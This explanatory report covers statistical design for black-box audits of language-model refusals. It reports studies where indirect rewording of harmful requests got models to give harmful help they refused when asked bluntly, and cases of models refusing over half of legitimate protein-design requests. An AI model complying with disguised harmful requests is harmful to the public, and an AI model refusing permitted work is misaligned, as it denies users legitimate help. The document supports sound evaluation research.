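# Black-Box Testing of AI Model Behaviour Under a Limited Query Budget

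## What a small-budget behavioural audit is

A behavioural audit of an AI model tests what the model does in use. The auditor sends it messages, reads the answers and looks for an unwanted pattern, such as one in the model's refusals. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline requests that would help someone do harm, and one would expect a model to decline more often as the harm grows.

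Suppose a model refuses 60% of mildly harmful requests, such as asking how to dodge a parking fine with a false excuse, but only 45% of seriously harmful ones, such as asking how to poison a water supply. An outside auditor suspects something like this but does not know the figures, and has 300 queries to find out.

This auditor has *black-box access*, which means they can send the model inputs and read its outputs, but cannot see its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its internal activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer). A *request* is a prompt written for the audit, and each time the auditor sends it counts as one *query*. The distinction matters because a model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. Sending 100 requests three times each uses up the whole *query budget* of 300, as does sending 300 requests once each.

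The requests, ranked from least to most harmful, form a *harm scale*. A *harm level* is a group of requests that the auditor treats as equally harmful. The *refusal rate* is the probability that the model refuses a request, or the average of that probability over a level. A *reversal* is a pair of requests or levels in which the more harmful one has the lower refusal rate. The example has two levels, and they form a reversal because the refusal rate is 45% at the more harmful level and 60% at the less harmful one. The refusal rate is *monotone* if it never falls as harm rises, in which case there are no reversals.

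A model can respond safely without refusing, for example by answering a question about poisons with a warning and a helpline number. Auditors therefore often ask a *judge*, a person or another model, to give each answer a *safety score*, with higher scores meaning safer answers. These scores can differ from refusal rates, and a reversal can occur in them too. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight model releases and found that the Claude models had the highest refusal rates, which contributed to their low harmfulness ratings. The rating scale put refusals in its lowest category of harm, so a model could earn a good rating by refusing often.

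### Why the order of the rates matters

A second model might refuse 45% of mild requests and 60% of grave ones, the reverse of the model above. On an equal mix, both refuse 52.5%, so a reader who sees only the overall rate cannot tell them apart. Yet out of 1,000 grave requests, the first model answers 550 and the second 400. In a test set with four mild requests for every grave one, the first model refuses 57% overall and the second 48%, so a ranking by average would favour the first model even though it refuses mild requests more often than grave ones.

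A low average refusal rate may also have an innocent explanation, since the developer may have decided that most mild requests deserve an answer. A reversal, in which the model refuses milder requests more often than more harmful ones, is harder to defend because it conflicts with any policy that treats greater harm as a stronger reason to refuse. However, if reasonable people would rank the requests differently, the fault may lie in the scale. Checking for reversals supplements the average but cannot replace it, because a model that refuses 5% of requests at every level of harm has no reversals but would be dangerous.

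Published refusal rates can show small dips as requests become more severe. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, refused 0, 17, 0 and 17% of intentionally harmful requests at four rising levels of severity. One refusal in six requests would produce a rate of 17%, and if each level had only six requests, a single different answer could create or remove the dip at the third level.

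### Why queries are few

Querying a model takes seconds, but evaluating its answer can take much longer. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) name the cost and time of annotation as a major bottleneck. They report that practitioners often use only 10 to 50 test cases, picking them by hand and adding more as results come in.

Automatic judges are the obvious solution to this problem, but they are less reliable than one would hope. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) used seven rules to reword 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of unsafe requests, into 1,836 variants. They sent these to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases as ones where a model had refused the original prompt but complied with the variant. Human reviewers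 confirmed 19 of them. In the rest, the rewording had lost the harmful intent or the model had not really complied.

Automatic judges can still be useful for estimating a refusal rate despite that result. With one answer per variant and model, the 293 unconfirmed flags are about 8% of all answers. An auditor looking for a gap of 15 points might tolerate that, provided the errors fall equally on both harm levels, but 293 is far too many when there are only 19 real failures. The human check also covered only the flagged cases, so the number of failures the classifiers missed is unknown.

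In *Audit Me If You Can*, a study of fairness audits, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) also list limits on the queries themselves: their price, providers' rate limits (caps on how many messages a customer may send in a given time) and European data-protection law, which requires anyone handling personal data to use no more of it than necessary. Their example budget is 1,000 calls to the model. They add that developers keep updating their systems, so an auditor who wants current results has to pay for the evaluation repeatedly.

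### Who runs such audits, and with what access

The outside evaluators most in the news in late 2026 have far more than black-box access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks but can demand narrow redactions.

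A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, depending on the task. Critics find the terms narrower than OpenAI had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees.

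Few organisations get this far. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few outside assessors can do rigorous work. Government institutes fall in the middle. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint work with the American and British bodies under voluntary agreements. Evaluators may also get ordinary access with some additions. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) queried the model through OpenAI's programming interface, could read its raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text.

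University groups like those of Moshood and Hartmann, and METR when it works alone, are in the position closest to that of the auditor with 300 queries. For example, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its 2025 study of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having had no company involvement.

Working from outside limits what an auditor can test. Moshood and colleagues collected 56 safety claims from the two developers' published documentation and judged that prompts alone could test 29 of them. For an audit of refusals, though, privileged access is not always better. Some outside evaluators receive models with lowered safeguards. OpenAI (2026) explained in an August post on cyber evaluations that such models show what a model is capable of, not how the public version ordinarily behaves. Refusal rates measured on them would therefore not describe the public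 version.

### False alarms, power and the choice of design

The auditor sees only the number of refusals in 150 queries at each level, not the true rates of 60% and 45%, and these counts vary by chance. Even if the true refusal rate were 50% at both levels, the observed rate would be lower for grave requests nearly half the time. So the auditor needs a threshold, say to report a reversal only if the observed rate for grave requests is at least 9.5 percentage points lower. For a model with equal rates near one half, that rule gives a *false alarm rate* of about 5%, which is the probability of reporting a fault that is not there. Statisticians call this the Type I error rate.

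*Power* is the probability of detecting a fault of a given size if it exists. For the 15-point reversal in the example, 300 queries and the 9.5-point threshold give a power of about 83%, assuming the usual normal approximation and a different request for every query. With 50 queries, the upper end of common practice, the auditor would have to raise the threshold to about 23 points to keep false alarms at 5%. That threshold is larger than the true gap, and power drops to about 28%. A hand-picked set of 50 cases can expose a gross failure, but it would usually miss this one.

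The reversal is even harder to detect when refusal rates are near 100%. Both models in the study by Moshood and colleagues refused more than 95% of the original prompts. If a model refused 98% of mild requests and 95% of grave ones, an auditor would need a little over 900 queries to have an 80% chance of detecting the reversal at the same false alarm rate. Requests that a model only sometimes refuses are therefore much more useful than notorious ones that it nearly always refuses.

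These calculations assume a *fixed design*, in which the auditor chooses the requests, the number of queries and the threshold before sending anything. In an *adaptive design*, the auditor uses earlier answers to help choose the next query. For example, if the first 60 answers suggest trouble with questions about poisons, the auditor sends more questions about poisons.

An adaptive method can need far fewer queries than stratified sampling, which draws set shares from each subgroup. Hartmann and colleagues used both to estimate the gap in how well a system's scores worked for two social groups. On a hate-speech classifier into which they had built a strong bias, the adaptive method needed 144 queries to come within 0.02 of the true gap, and stratified sampling needed 5,956. On biographies scored by GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model with a much smaller gap, the figures were 340 and 1,748 at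 the same tolerance, and 148 and 212 at a tolerance of 0.05. Neither test measured refusals, where each answer gives only a yes or a no, so reductions this large may not carry over to them.

Flexibility also invalidates the usual calculation of the false-alarm rate. Suppose the auditor recomputes the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the two rates were equal) after every answer and stops as soon as it drops below 5%. Zhou and colleagues point out that, with no limit on queries, this auditor is certain to eventually report a reversal even if none exists. A budget of 300 queries limits this risk but doesn't remove it. They instead use an e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays valid no matter how the auditor chooses queries or when the auditor stops. In their experiments, they sometimes reached a conclusion with it after as few as 20 observations.

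### Is there a reversal, how large is it, and where?

An auditor might want to know whether the model has a reversal, how big it is, or where on the harm scale it occurs. A test design that works well for one of these questions can work poorly for the others.

One convincing pair is enough to show that a reversal exists, so the auditor can use the whole budget where they most suspect one, without learning the rate anywhere else. Zhou and colleagues' test similarly looks for evidence that the model falls below a required standard on some group of inputs, without having to identify the worst group or measure how badly the model does on it. When the scale is long and nobody knows where to look, the auditor can use *testers* from computer science, which are procedures that accept every monotone function and probably reject any that is far from monotone.

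Measuring the size of a gap requires a representative sample. Hartmann and colleagues note that red teaming, in which people deliberately hunt for a model's worst behaviour, provides evidence of failures but no estimate of how common they are. An auditor who keeps only the requests that the model handled worst will overstate the gap. Even a representative sample gives an imprecise estimate at this budget. If the 300 answers showed rates of 60% and 45%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 4 to 26 points. To narrow it to 5 points either way, the auditor would need about 750 queries per level, or 1,500 in all.

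Locating a reversal leaves even fewer queries for each comparison. On a scale of ten levels, 300 queries allow 30 per level, so the observed difference between two neighbouring levels has a standard error (its typical chance fluctuation) of about 13 points, nearly as large as the gap in the example. Ten levels also form 45 pairs. If the model refused at the same rate at every level, testing every pair at a 5% false alarm rate would produce about two false reversals on average. The auditor could instead use 200 queries to find the most suspicious pair and the other 100 to retest only that pair, so that the answers used to find the gap are not also used to confirm it. But with 50 new queries at each of the two levels, the chance of confirming a true 15-point reversal is only about 44%.

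## Ranking requests by harm and scoring the answers

Whether a test finds a reversal depends on how the auditor ranks the requests by harm and the answers by safety. A mistake in either ranking can create a false reversal or hide a real one. Extra queries do not correct the mistake, because they only measure the wrong comparison more precisely.

To build a harm scale, the auditor decides what "more harmful" means, writes requests that differ in harm and as little else as possible, asks independent raters to rank them by harm, and drops the pairs that the raters dispute. All of this should happen before the first query, because an auditor who has seen the answers may be tempted to reject pairs that gave awkward results.

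### Deciding what "more harmful" means

An auditor could rank requests by *severity*, the damage that would result if someone carried them out, or by *likelihood*, how likely someone with the model's answer is to carry them out. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the two. It infers likelihood from *execution cost*, which covers the expertise, equipment and time an act requires and the legal obstacles to it, and treats acts with a higher execution cost as less likely. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rated each request's severity and execution cost on scales up to 5, and people checked a sample of the cost ratings.

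These definitions can rank the same requests differently. Helping someone build a nuclear bomb is more severe than helping with a stabbing, but the stabbing is much more likely to happen. If the auditor multiplies severity by likelihood, the order depends on how much damage each severity rating represents. Suppose half the people who get an answer to a severity-3 request would act on it, compared with 1% for a severity-5 request. Multiplying gives 1.5 for the severity-3 request and 0.05 for the severity-5 one. But if each extra point of severity means ten times the damage, the products are 500 and 1,000, so the severity-5 request ranks first.

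The auditor can avoid this problem by choosing requests that are about equally hard to carry out. Ranking them by severity then gives the same order as ranking them by expected harm, whatever numbers the auditor assigns to the ratings. Requests that are easy to carry out work well because they are what people mostly send. In two large collections of real chatbot conversations, Chen and colleagues found that harmful prompts had average difficulty ratings of 1.35 and 1.13. The average for prompts in four common safety test sets was about one and a half times as high.

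### Writing requests that differ only in harm

If the mild requests are about tax and the serious ones are about explosives, a difference in refusals could be due to the subject rather than the harm. Matched requests avoid this by keeping the subject and the task fixed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* gives an example with five levels of harm, all about handling money: setting a monthly budget, moving money between one's own accounts to avoid a fee, keeping cash deposits below the reporting threshold, hiding business income from the tax authority, and laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale.

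The requests in this ladder share a subject but differ in wording. The top request names the crime, while the one about cash deposits describes an offence without naming it. A model that only reacts to the word "launder" would refuse the top request more often, even if it could not tell which act was worse.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) matches requests more mechanically. Its 141 prompts form 47 triples, each setting the same protein-design task for three target proteins, one per tier. The "benign" target is a human protein with no biosecurity flag. The "borderline" target comes from an organism that laboratories must handle at the second-highest level of containment, or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. The "dual-use" target is a toxin, or comes from an organism that needs the highest containment or is on the US government's list of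 dangerous agents. Prompt length did not differ significantly between the tiers.

Even so, the prompts are imperfectly matched. In the triple that Weidener and colleagues give as an example, the benign and dual-use prompts name different software and ask for different binding strengths. The dual-use prompt also labels its target a "select agent", the official term for a listed pathogen or toxin. A model could respond to that label alone, regardless of the task.

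Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the effect of wording alone. The study used 647 harmful requests from three public test sets: 286 from StrongREJECT, 193 from Aegis 2.0 and 168 from HarmBench. Each request had three versions. The indirect version implied its aim, the direct version stated it, and the blunt version stated it without softening. Karne kept the original request as one version and generated the other two. Two language models checked that all three versions asked for the same thing and became more explicit in the intended order. Two human annotators confirmed both points, though they were less consistent in telling direct from blunt.

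Karne then sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight responses complied. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests (52.6%), 71 of the direct ones (11.0%) and 12 of the blunt ones (1.9%). It answered 60 of the requests in their original wording. The same pattern appeared in each of the three test sets, and the study's main results held for a second model, Qwen3-32B.

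Karne tested whether indirect requests are just milder ones that the model is right to answer, using the 344 requests that Gemma refused in all eight blunt attempts but answered in a softer version. Two automatic graders judged the answers against the original request, not the softened wording. For 297 of the 344 (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful, so in most cases the softer wording obtained the same harmful help.

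The counts exaggerate how often Gemma complied, because a request was counted if even one of its eight responses complied. The share of individual responses that complied could be anywhere from 7% to 53% for indirect requests, and was at most 2% for blunt ones. Gemma clearly complied more often with indirect requests, but the difference in refusal rates could be much smaller than 340 against 12 suggests.

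The wording of requests can create a reversal in an audit or hide one. If the mild requests were blunt and the grave ones indirect, Gemma would answer about 2% of the mild requests and 53% of the grave ones by Karne's count, even if harm had no effect on its answers. The auditor would then report a large reversal. If the grave requests were the blunt ones, their wording could raise refusals enough to mask a real reversal.

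One remedy is to write every request in all three wordings, so that each wording makes up a third of each harm level. With two levels and 300 queries, that allows 50 queries for each combination of level and wording. A less demanding option is to use one wording throughout and limit the conclusion to that wording. For a model like Gemma, which refuses nearly all blunt requests, the indirect wording would be more informative. Rewording can also remove the harmful intent, as Moshood and colleagues found, so someone has to check each version against the original.

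The same care applies to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on 36 of their requests with five models. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points between these prompts. The other three models' rates varied by 27 to 87 points, mostly because one prompt told the model to refuse when in doubt. An auditor should therefore use one system prompt at every harm level and publish it with the results.

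### Checking the order with independent raters

The person who wrote the requests is badly placed to rank them by harm. Raters who have not seen the model's answers should judge which request in each pair would do more harm under the chosen definition, with the two shown in random order and "cannot tell" allowed as an answer. It is also worth asking them separately which request is more explicit, since a pair can pass the harm check and still differ in how explicit the wording is.

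A strict rule is to keep a pair only if every rater confirms the intended order. Three raters who were guessing would all confirm it for one pair in eight, which is too often to be reassuring, while five would do so for one pair in 32.

Instead of dropping a disputed pair, the auditor can merge its two requests into one harm level. In the money ladder above, raters would surely agree that laundering is worse than budgeting, but they might disagree about whether hiding income from the tax authority is worse than keeping deposits below the reporting threshold, so the auditor could merge those two. An audit that drops or merges disputed pairs can show whether the model gets clear cases in the wrong order, but it provides no evidence about close ones.

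RefusalBench assigns its tiers using official lists rather than raters. This makes the scale easy to reproduce, but the lists rank organisms and toxins by danger, and a request about a dangerous organism is not necessarily dangerous. The borderline prompt in the printed triple asks for a protein that binds tightly to a tuberculosis protein. Such a protein could be a step towards a drug or a diagnostic test, and a biologist might well judge the request no more harmful than the same one about a human protein. A unanimity rule could easily exclude the pair.

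### One scale or several

Putting all requests on one scale is simplest if a model that is strict about one kind of harm is about equally strict about the others. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They used results from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, for 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. Two language models had scored each answer, and Stewart and colleagues counted an item as passed only if both scores were perfect.

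Their method, *item response theory*, comes from exam design. In its basic form, the probability that a model passes an item is σ(a × (θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A single θ for each model should be enough to predict its results if harmful refusal is one tendency, but each model needs several θs if there are several tendencies.

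Stewart and colleagues fitted their statistical models to four-fifths of the results and tested the predictions on the remaining fifth, repeating this with five different splits. One version used three abilities for each AI model: direct harmful requests, requests set inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. It predicted the results better than the best single-ability version in every split. Its average log-loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to what happened, was 0.258 compared with 0.322. This means the typical probability it assigned to the true result was about 77% instead of 72%.

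Copyright explains much of this. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends partly on whether it memorised the text, which has little to do with judging harm. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, separate abilities for direct requests and scenarios still predicted better than a single ability in all five splits, but the difference was small. The log-loss was 0.278 with separate abilities and 0.293 with a single one, which means the observed outcomes were given an average (geometric mean) probability of about 76% rather than 75%. They do not claim that this establishes two distinct tendencies. The 81 models are also a convenience sample, with many from the same few developers, so the result may not carry over to other models.

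A blended score can still mislead. Stewart and colleagues found that 13 items showed a difference between OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability, but only one did when they matched the models separately on direct, scenario and copyright items. This fits the idea that the overall score mixes several behaviours, although matching by type can also hide real differences between developers.

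Suppose an auditor fills the mild end of a harm scale with requests for song lyrics and the severe end with requests about violence, and the model refuses 95% of the lyrics requests and 85% of the violent ones. The model refuses a smaller share of requests at the severe end, but this may be because the developer trained it hard to avoid copyright claims. To test whether the model becomes more lenient as violence gets worse, the auditor needs a separate scale for each kind of request, or at least the same mix of kinds at every level.

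Harm can be ranked across subjects even though HarmBench has several dimensions. The audit by Stewart and colleagues concerns how models differ, and people can still agree that a bomb is worse than a pirated song. A reversal between subjects can therefore conflict with a developer's policy, but it needs a different explanation from a reversal within one subject.

### Reversals reported so far

Chen and colleagues claim that models guard well against harmful acts that are hard to carry out and poorly against easy ones, a pattern they call "inverse risk calibration". They sorted the prompts in SORRY-Bench by severity and by how hard the requested act is to carry out, then measured how often a gpt-oss model complied. At severity 3, it complied with 34.4% of the requests in the easiest group, 6.9% in the next, and none in the hardest.

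Whether this is a reversal depends on the definition of harm. If easier acts count as more harmful because they are more likely to happen, the model refused less as harm rose. If harm means severity, the same data are close to what one would hope for. Among requests for the easiest acts at each severity, compliance fell from 86.5% at severity 0 to 59.0%, 38.2%, 34.4% and 10.0% at severities 1 to 4.

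Cost may not be the cause of the pattern. The prompts were not matched, so cheap and costly requests of the same severity could also differ in subject. It is also unclear which model the figures describe, because the text names gpt-oss-120b and the chart's caption names the smaller gpt-oss-20b. If the text is right, the same model rated the requests and then answered them.

The GPT-5.5 result in RefusalBench is a better candidate, because Weidener and colleagues matched the requests and meant the tiers to reflect risk. In May 2026 they sent each prompt five times to 19 models, giving 235 answers per model and tier. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts, 51.9% of the borderline ones and 87.7% of the dual-use ones. The drop from benign to borderline is 6 points, or 14 of 235 answers.

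That is not enough to rule out chance. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.6 points. But answers to the same prompt tend to agree. If all five always agreed, each tier would effectively have only 47 answers, and the standard error would be about 10 points. A test that used the matching might be more precise, but the two overall rates alone can't show whether the drop is due to chance. GPT-5.5's drop was also the largest among 19 models, and the largest of many chance differences will often look impressive. The other drops between neighbouring tiers, in five models, were all under 2 points.

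If new triples confirmed the dip, it would mostly show excessive caution about harmless work. GPT-5.5 refused all 75 attempts at 15 separate prompts that Weidener and colleagues wrote to be unmistakably dangerous, but it also refused more than half of the legitimate requests. If biologists disputed the order of the benign and borderline prompts, as they might for the tuberculosis example, there would be no reversal to explain.

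Weidener and colleagues also summarise each model with *Youden's J*, here the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. GPT-5.5 has a positive score of 0.298 despite the dip, because J leaves out the borderline tier. An auditor looking for reversals should therefore not rely on a score that compares only the benign and dual-use tiers. Only DeepSeek R1 had a negative J, at −0.004. That figure comes from a single refusal in 235 benign answers and none in 235 dual-use answers, though Weidener and colleagues describe the model as inverting the relationship between risk and refusal.

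The small dip in OLMo-3's refusal rates is even weaker evidence. The appendix of *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* adds a fifth level, where the model again refused 17% of requests. It also mentions 30 pairs of requests, which suggests that each level had six harmful requests and that the model refused three in total. If those three refusals had been spread at random over the 30 requests, the chance of some level having a lower refusal rate than a milder one would have been 92%.

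### Refusal labels and safety scores

The comparison so far has been between refusals and all other answers, but many answers fall between refusal and full compliance. Weidener and colleagues sorted answers into five classes: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-responsive answers. In an indirect refusal, the model changes the subject or answers a narrower question. Non-responsive answers are off-topic, cut short or empty. Across all models and tiers, about 16% of answers were partial compliance, meaning the model addressed the task but hedged and left out substantial parts.

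Partial compliance can matter a great deal when comparing models. On dual-use prompts, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each complied fully 16.2% of the time, but Grok refused 81.7% of the time and Gemini only 17.0%. Another 64.3% of Gemini's answers were partial compliance. Grok looks far safer by refusal rate, but the two would be about equally safe if Gemini's partial answers contained nothing useful to an attacker.

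To compute a safety score, the auditor has to choose a value for partial compliance. If full compliance scores 0, partial compliance scores 0.5, and any refusal or non-responsive answer scores 1, Grok averages 0.83 and Gemini 0.52. Raising the value of partial compliance to 0.9 increases Gemini's average to 0.77 but barely changes Grok's. Neither value is right in general, because a partial answer can be anything from a complete procedure with a disclaimer to a harmless change of subject, as Weidener and colleagues point out. They leave reading these answers for their content to a later study.

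A model's refusal rate can show a reversal when its safety score does not, and vice versa. For example, a model might refuse 60% of mild requests and answer the rest in full, but refuse only 45% of grave requests and give vague warnings for the rest. Its refusal rate shows a reversal, even though its answers become safer as harm rises. Another model might refuse half the requests at both levels, but give useless answers to the remaining mild requests and full instructions for the remaining grave ones, so its safety score shows a serious reversal while its refusal rate stays flat.

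Small labelling decisions can have the same effect. RefusalBench's main table gives DeepSeek R1 a refusal rate of 0.4% on benign prompts, while its supplement gives 11.9%, apparently because the supplement also counts non-responsive answers as refusals. On dual-use prompts, R1 never refused, but 4.7% of its answers were non-responsive. Under the wider definition, the reversal would grow from a negligible 0.4 points to about 7. The paper also gives a second set of benign and borderline rates for GPT-5.5, 59.1% and 50.2%, which makes its dip 9 points instead of 6. An auditor who chose the definition after seeing the results could pick the one that best supported a preferred conclusion.

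Unlike refusal labels, safety scores can fall as requests become more harmful, even if the model treats every request alike. This tends to happen when the judge rates how dangerous an answer is overall, because an equally helpful answer then scores lower on a graver subject. The harm scale already accounts for the severity of the request, so the score should measure only how much usable help the answer gives. As in Karne's study, the judge should compare the answer with the original aim so that softened wording does not earn a better score.

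For a refusal audit, it is probably most useful to record both a refusal label and a harm score. The label is quicker to assign and easier for people to agree on, and the score shows whether the answers that weren't refusals were harmful. The auditor should decide in advance which of the two will determine the audit's result.

### How the judge's errors create a false reversal

A judge's mistakes do relatively little damage if they occur equally often at every harm level, because they shrink a real gap between levels but cannot create one. A judge that is less accurate at one level than at another is a bigger problem, because it can create a false gap.

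Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests at both the mild and grave levels, so there is no reversal. The judge correctly labels 95% of refusals at the mild level but only 80% at the grave level, perhaps because the model declines grave requests with long, sympathetic explanations that look like answers. The judge also mislabels 5% of answers as refusals at both levels.

If r is the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the judge labels correctly, and f the share of answers that it wrongly labels as refusals, the measured refusal rate is r × s + (1 − r) × f. For mild requests this is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05, or 77%. For grave requests it is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05, or 65%. The auditor sees a 12-point reversal, with grave requests apparently refused less often than mild ones, although the true refusal rate is 80% for both.

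With 150 answers per level and the 9.5-point threshold from the earlier example, the auditor would report this false reversal about two times in three, although the threshold is meant to limit false alarms to 5%. With ten times as many answers, the chance would be about 94%. The same kind of error can also hide a real reversal. If the true refusal rates were 80% for mild requests and 70% for grave ones, and the judge recognised 80% of mild refusals and 95% of grave ones, the measured rates would be 65% and 68%.

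An auditor who knows s and f can recover the true rate as (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f). In the first example this gives (0.77 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 for mild requests and (0.65 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 for grave ones, which both come to 80%. The correction needs separate values for each level. If the auditor used the judge's average recognition rate of 87.5% for both, the corrected rates would be 87% and 73%, and the false reversal would widen from 12 points to almost 15.

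Differences of this kind occur in real judges. Weidener and colleagues compared a simple program that looks for refusal phrases with a panel of three language models, using 50 items from each tier. They agreed on every benign item and on 96% of the items in each of the borderline and dual-use tiers. The program had missed a hedged refusal in all four disagreements. Four cases are too few to prove a trend, but missing refusals only on riskier requests is the error that produces a false reversal.

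Agreement between judges is somewhat reassuring, but judges that share a blind spot can all be wrong. Weidener and colleagues' panel disagreed badly on just 2% of answers, and nearly all of those disputes were about which kind of refusal had occurred. However, two of the three judges became unavailable for the test of system prompts, and one of the replacements, Writer's Palmyra X5, labelled 58% of answers non-responsive, compared with 17% and 10% for the other two judges. Weidener and colleagues read these answers, found that many were long technical replies, and stopped counting non-responsive answers as refusals in that test.

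Estimating a judge's error rates takes a fair amount of human reading. If people check 50 true refusals at the grave level and the judge labelled 40 of them correctly, the estimate of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 points, and that uncertainty carries over into the corrected refusal rate. With a budget of only 300 queries, it may be simpler for people to label every answer. At two minutes each, this takes one reader ten hours. Readers can usually guess how harmful a request was, but the auditor can shuffle the harm levels together and not tell readers which pattern the auditor is testing for. If people can read only a sample, it should come from every harm level and include answers the judge labelled as compliance, because any missed refusals would be among them.

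## Comparing a few harm levels when answers vary between runs

An audit for reversals usually compares three to six harm levels, with many requests in each. Chance affects the result because the auditor has only a sample of the requests that could belong to each level, and because the answer to the same request can vary between runs.

### Why one pair of answers proves little

Suppose a model correctly refuses a grave request more often than a mild one, on 90% of runs compared with 80%. If the auditor sends each request once, there is still an 8% chance (0.80 × 0.10) that the model refuses the mild one and answers the grave one. Fifty pairs like this would produce about four such cases on average. Printed side by side, the responses in those cases would look alarming, even though the model is more likely to refuse the grave request in every pair.

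Repeating the two requests can show whether chance explains the difference between them. If the model refused the mild request in 45 of 50 runs and the grave one in 25 of 50, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But this would show a reversal only for that pair, perhaps because of how the requests were worded. The model could still refuse the other grave requests more often than the other mild ones.

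Refusals vary between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each prompt 20 times, five times at each of four *temperatures*. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. A judge model labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts produced answers with different labels.

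Even at temperature 0, the label changed for 5 to 12% of the prompts. Some of these changes came from the judge. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 produced the same text five times, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts. Larger commercial models may be steadier than the ones Larsen tested.

### More requests or more repeats

An auditor with 150 queries for a harm level could send 150 requests once each or 50 requests three times each. If they send m requests k times each, the variance of the level's average refusal rate is

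σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mk).

The *between-request variance*, σ_b², measures how much the refusal probability varies across requests. The *within-request variance*, σ_w², measures how much the answer to the same request varies between runs. If the model refuses a request with probability p, the variance for that request is p(1 − p), and σ_w² is the average of these variances over the requests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of evaluation scores in the same way.

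Sending more requests reduces both terms, but repeating each one more often reduces only the second. If the total number of queries N = mk is fixed, the variance is (kσ_b² + σ_w²)/N, which is smallest when k = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same result for a different statistic. When only queries cost money, the auditor should send as many different requests as possible, once each.

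For example, suppose σ_b² is 0.12 and σ_w² is 0.08. With yes-or-no labels, the two add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall refusal rate, so these values fit a level where the model refuses about 72% of the time. Sending 150 requests once gives a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Sending 50 requests three times gives 5.4 points, about the same as sending 68 requests once.

Larsen nevertheless recommends at least three runs per prompt. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 runs only 92.5% of the time, and three answers matched it 95.1% of the time. Repeats help an auditor who wants to label each request correctly. But the average of single answers is already an unbiased estimate of a level's refusal rate, even though some requests would get a different label on another run.

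New requests aren't free, though, because people have to write and rank them. If preparing a request costs as much as c queries, m requests cost m(c + k), and the best number of repeats is

k = √(cσ_w²/σ_b²).

If reading an answer takes two minutes and preparing a request takes 40, c is about 20. With the variances above, k is √(20 × 0.08/0.12), or about 3.7. A budget equivalent to 3,000 queries for one level would then cover 125 requests with four runs each and give a standard error of 3.3 points. The same budget would cover 142 requests with one run each and give a standard error of 3.8 points. The exact choice of k matters little, because any value from two to seven gives a variance within 6% of the best.

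The auditor can estimate both variances with a small pilot that runs each request twice. If the runs are independent and a request gets the label with probability p, its two labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so σ_w² is half the share of requests whose labels differ. If 8 of 50 requests get different labels, σ_w² is about 0.08. Subtracting it from p(1 − p), with p now the overall rate, gives σ_b². Larsen's results for Llama at temperature 1 imply that two runs of the same prompt got different labels 12 or 13% of the time, which would put σ_w² for a refusal label at no more than about 0.07.

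*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to repeat some requests. If an auditor sends every request once and the model refuses half of them, it might always refuse that half, or it might refuse every request half the time. Single runs cannot distinguish these cases. With a budget of 1,100 answers for 880 coding tasks, Cheng and colleagues ran every task once and a random 220 a second time, then used the disagreements between the two runs to calculate the confidence interval. In 15 of 16 model configurations, the intervals were narrower on average than those from sampling runs at random. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

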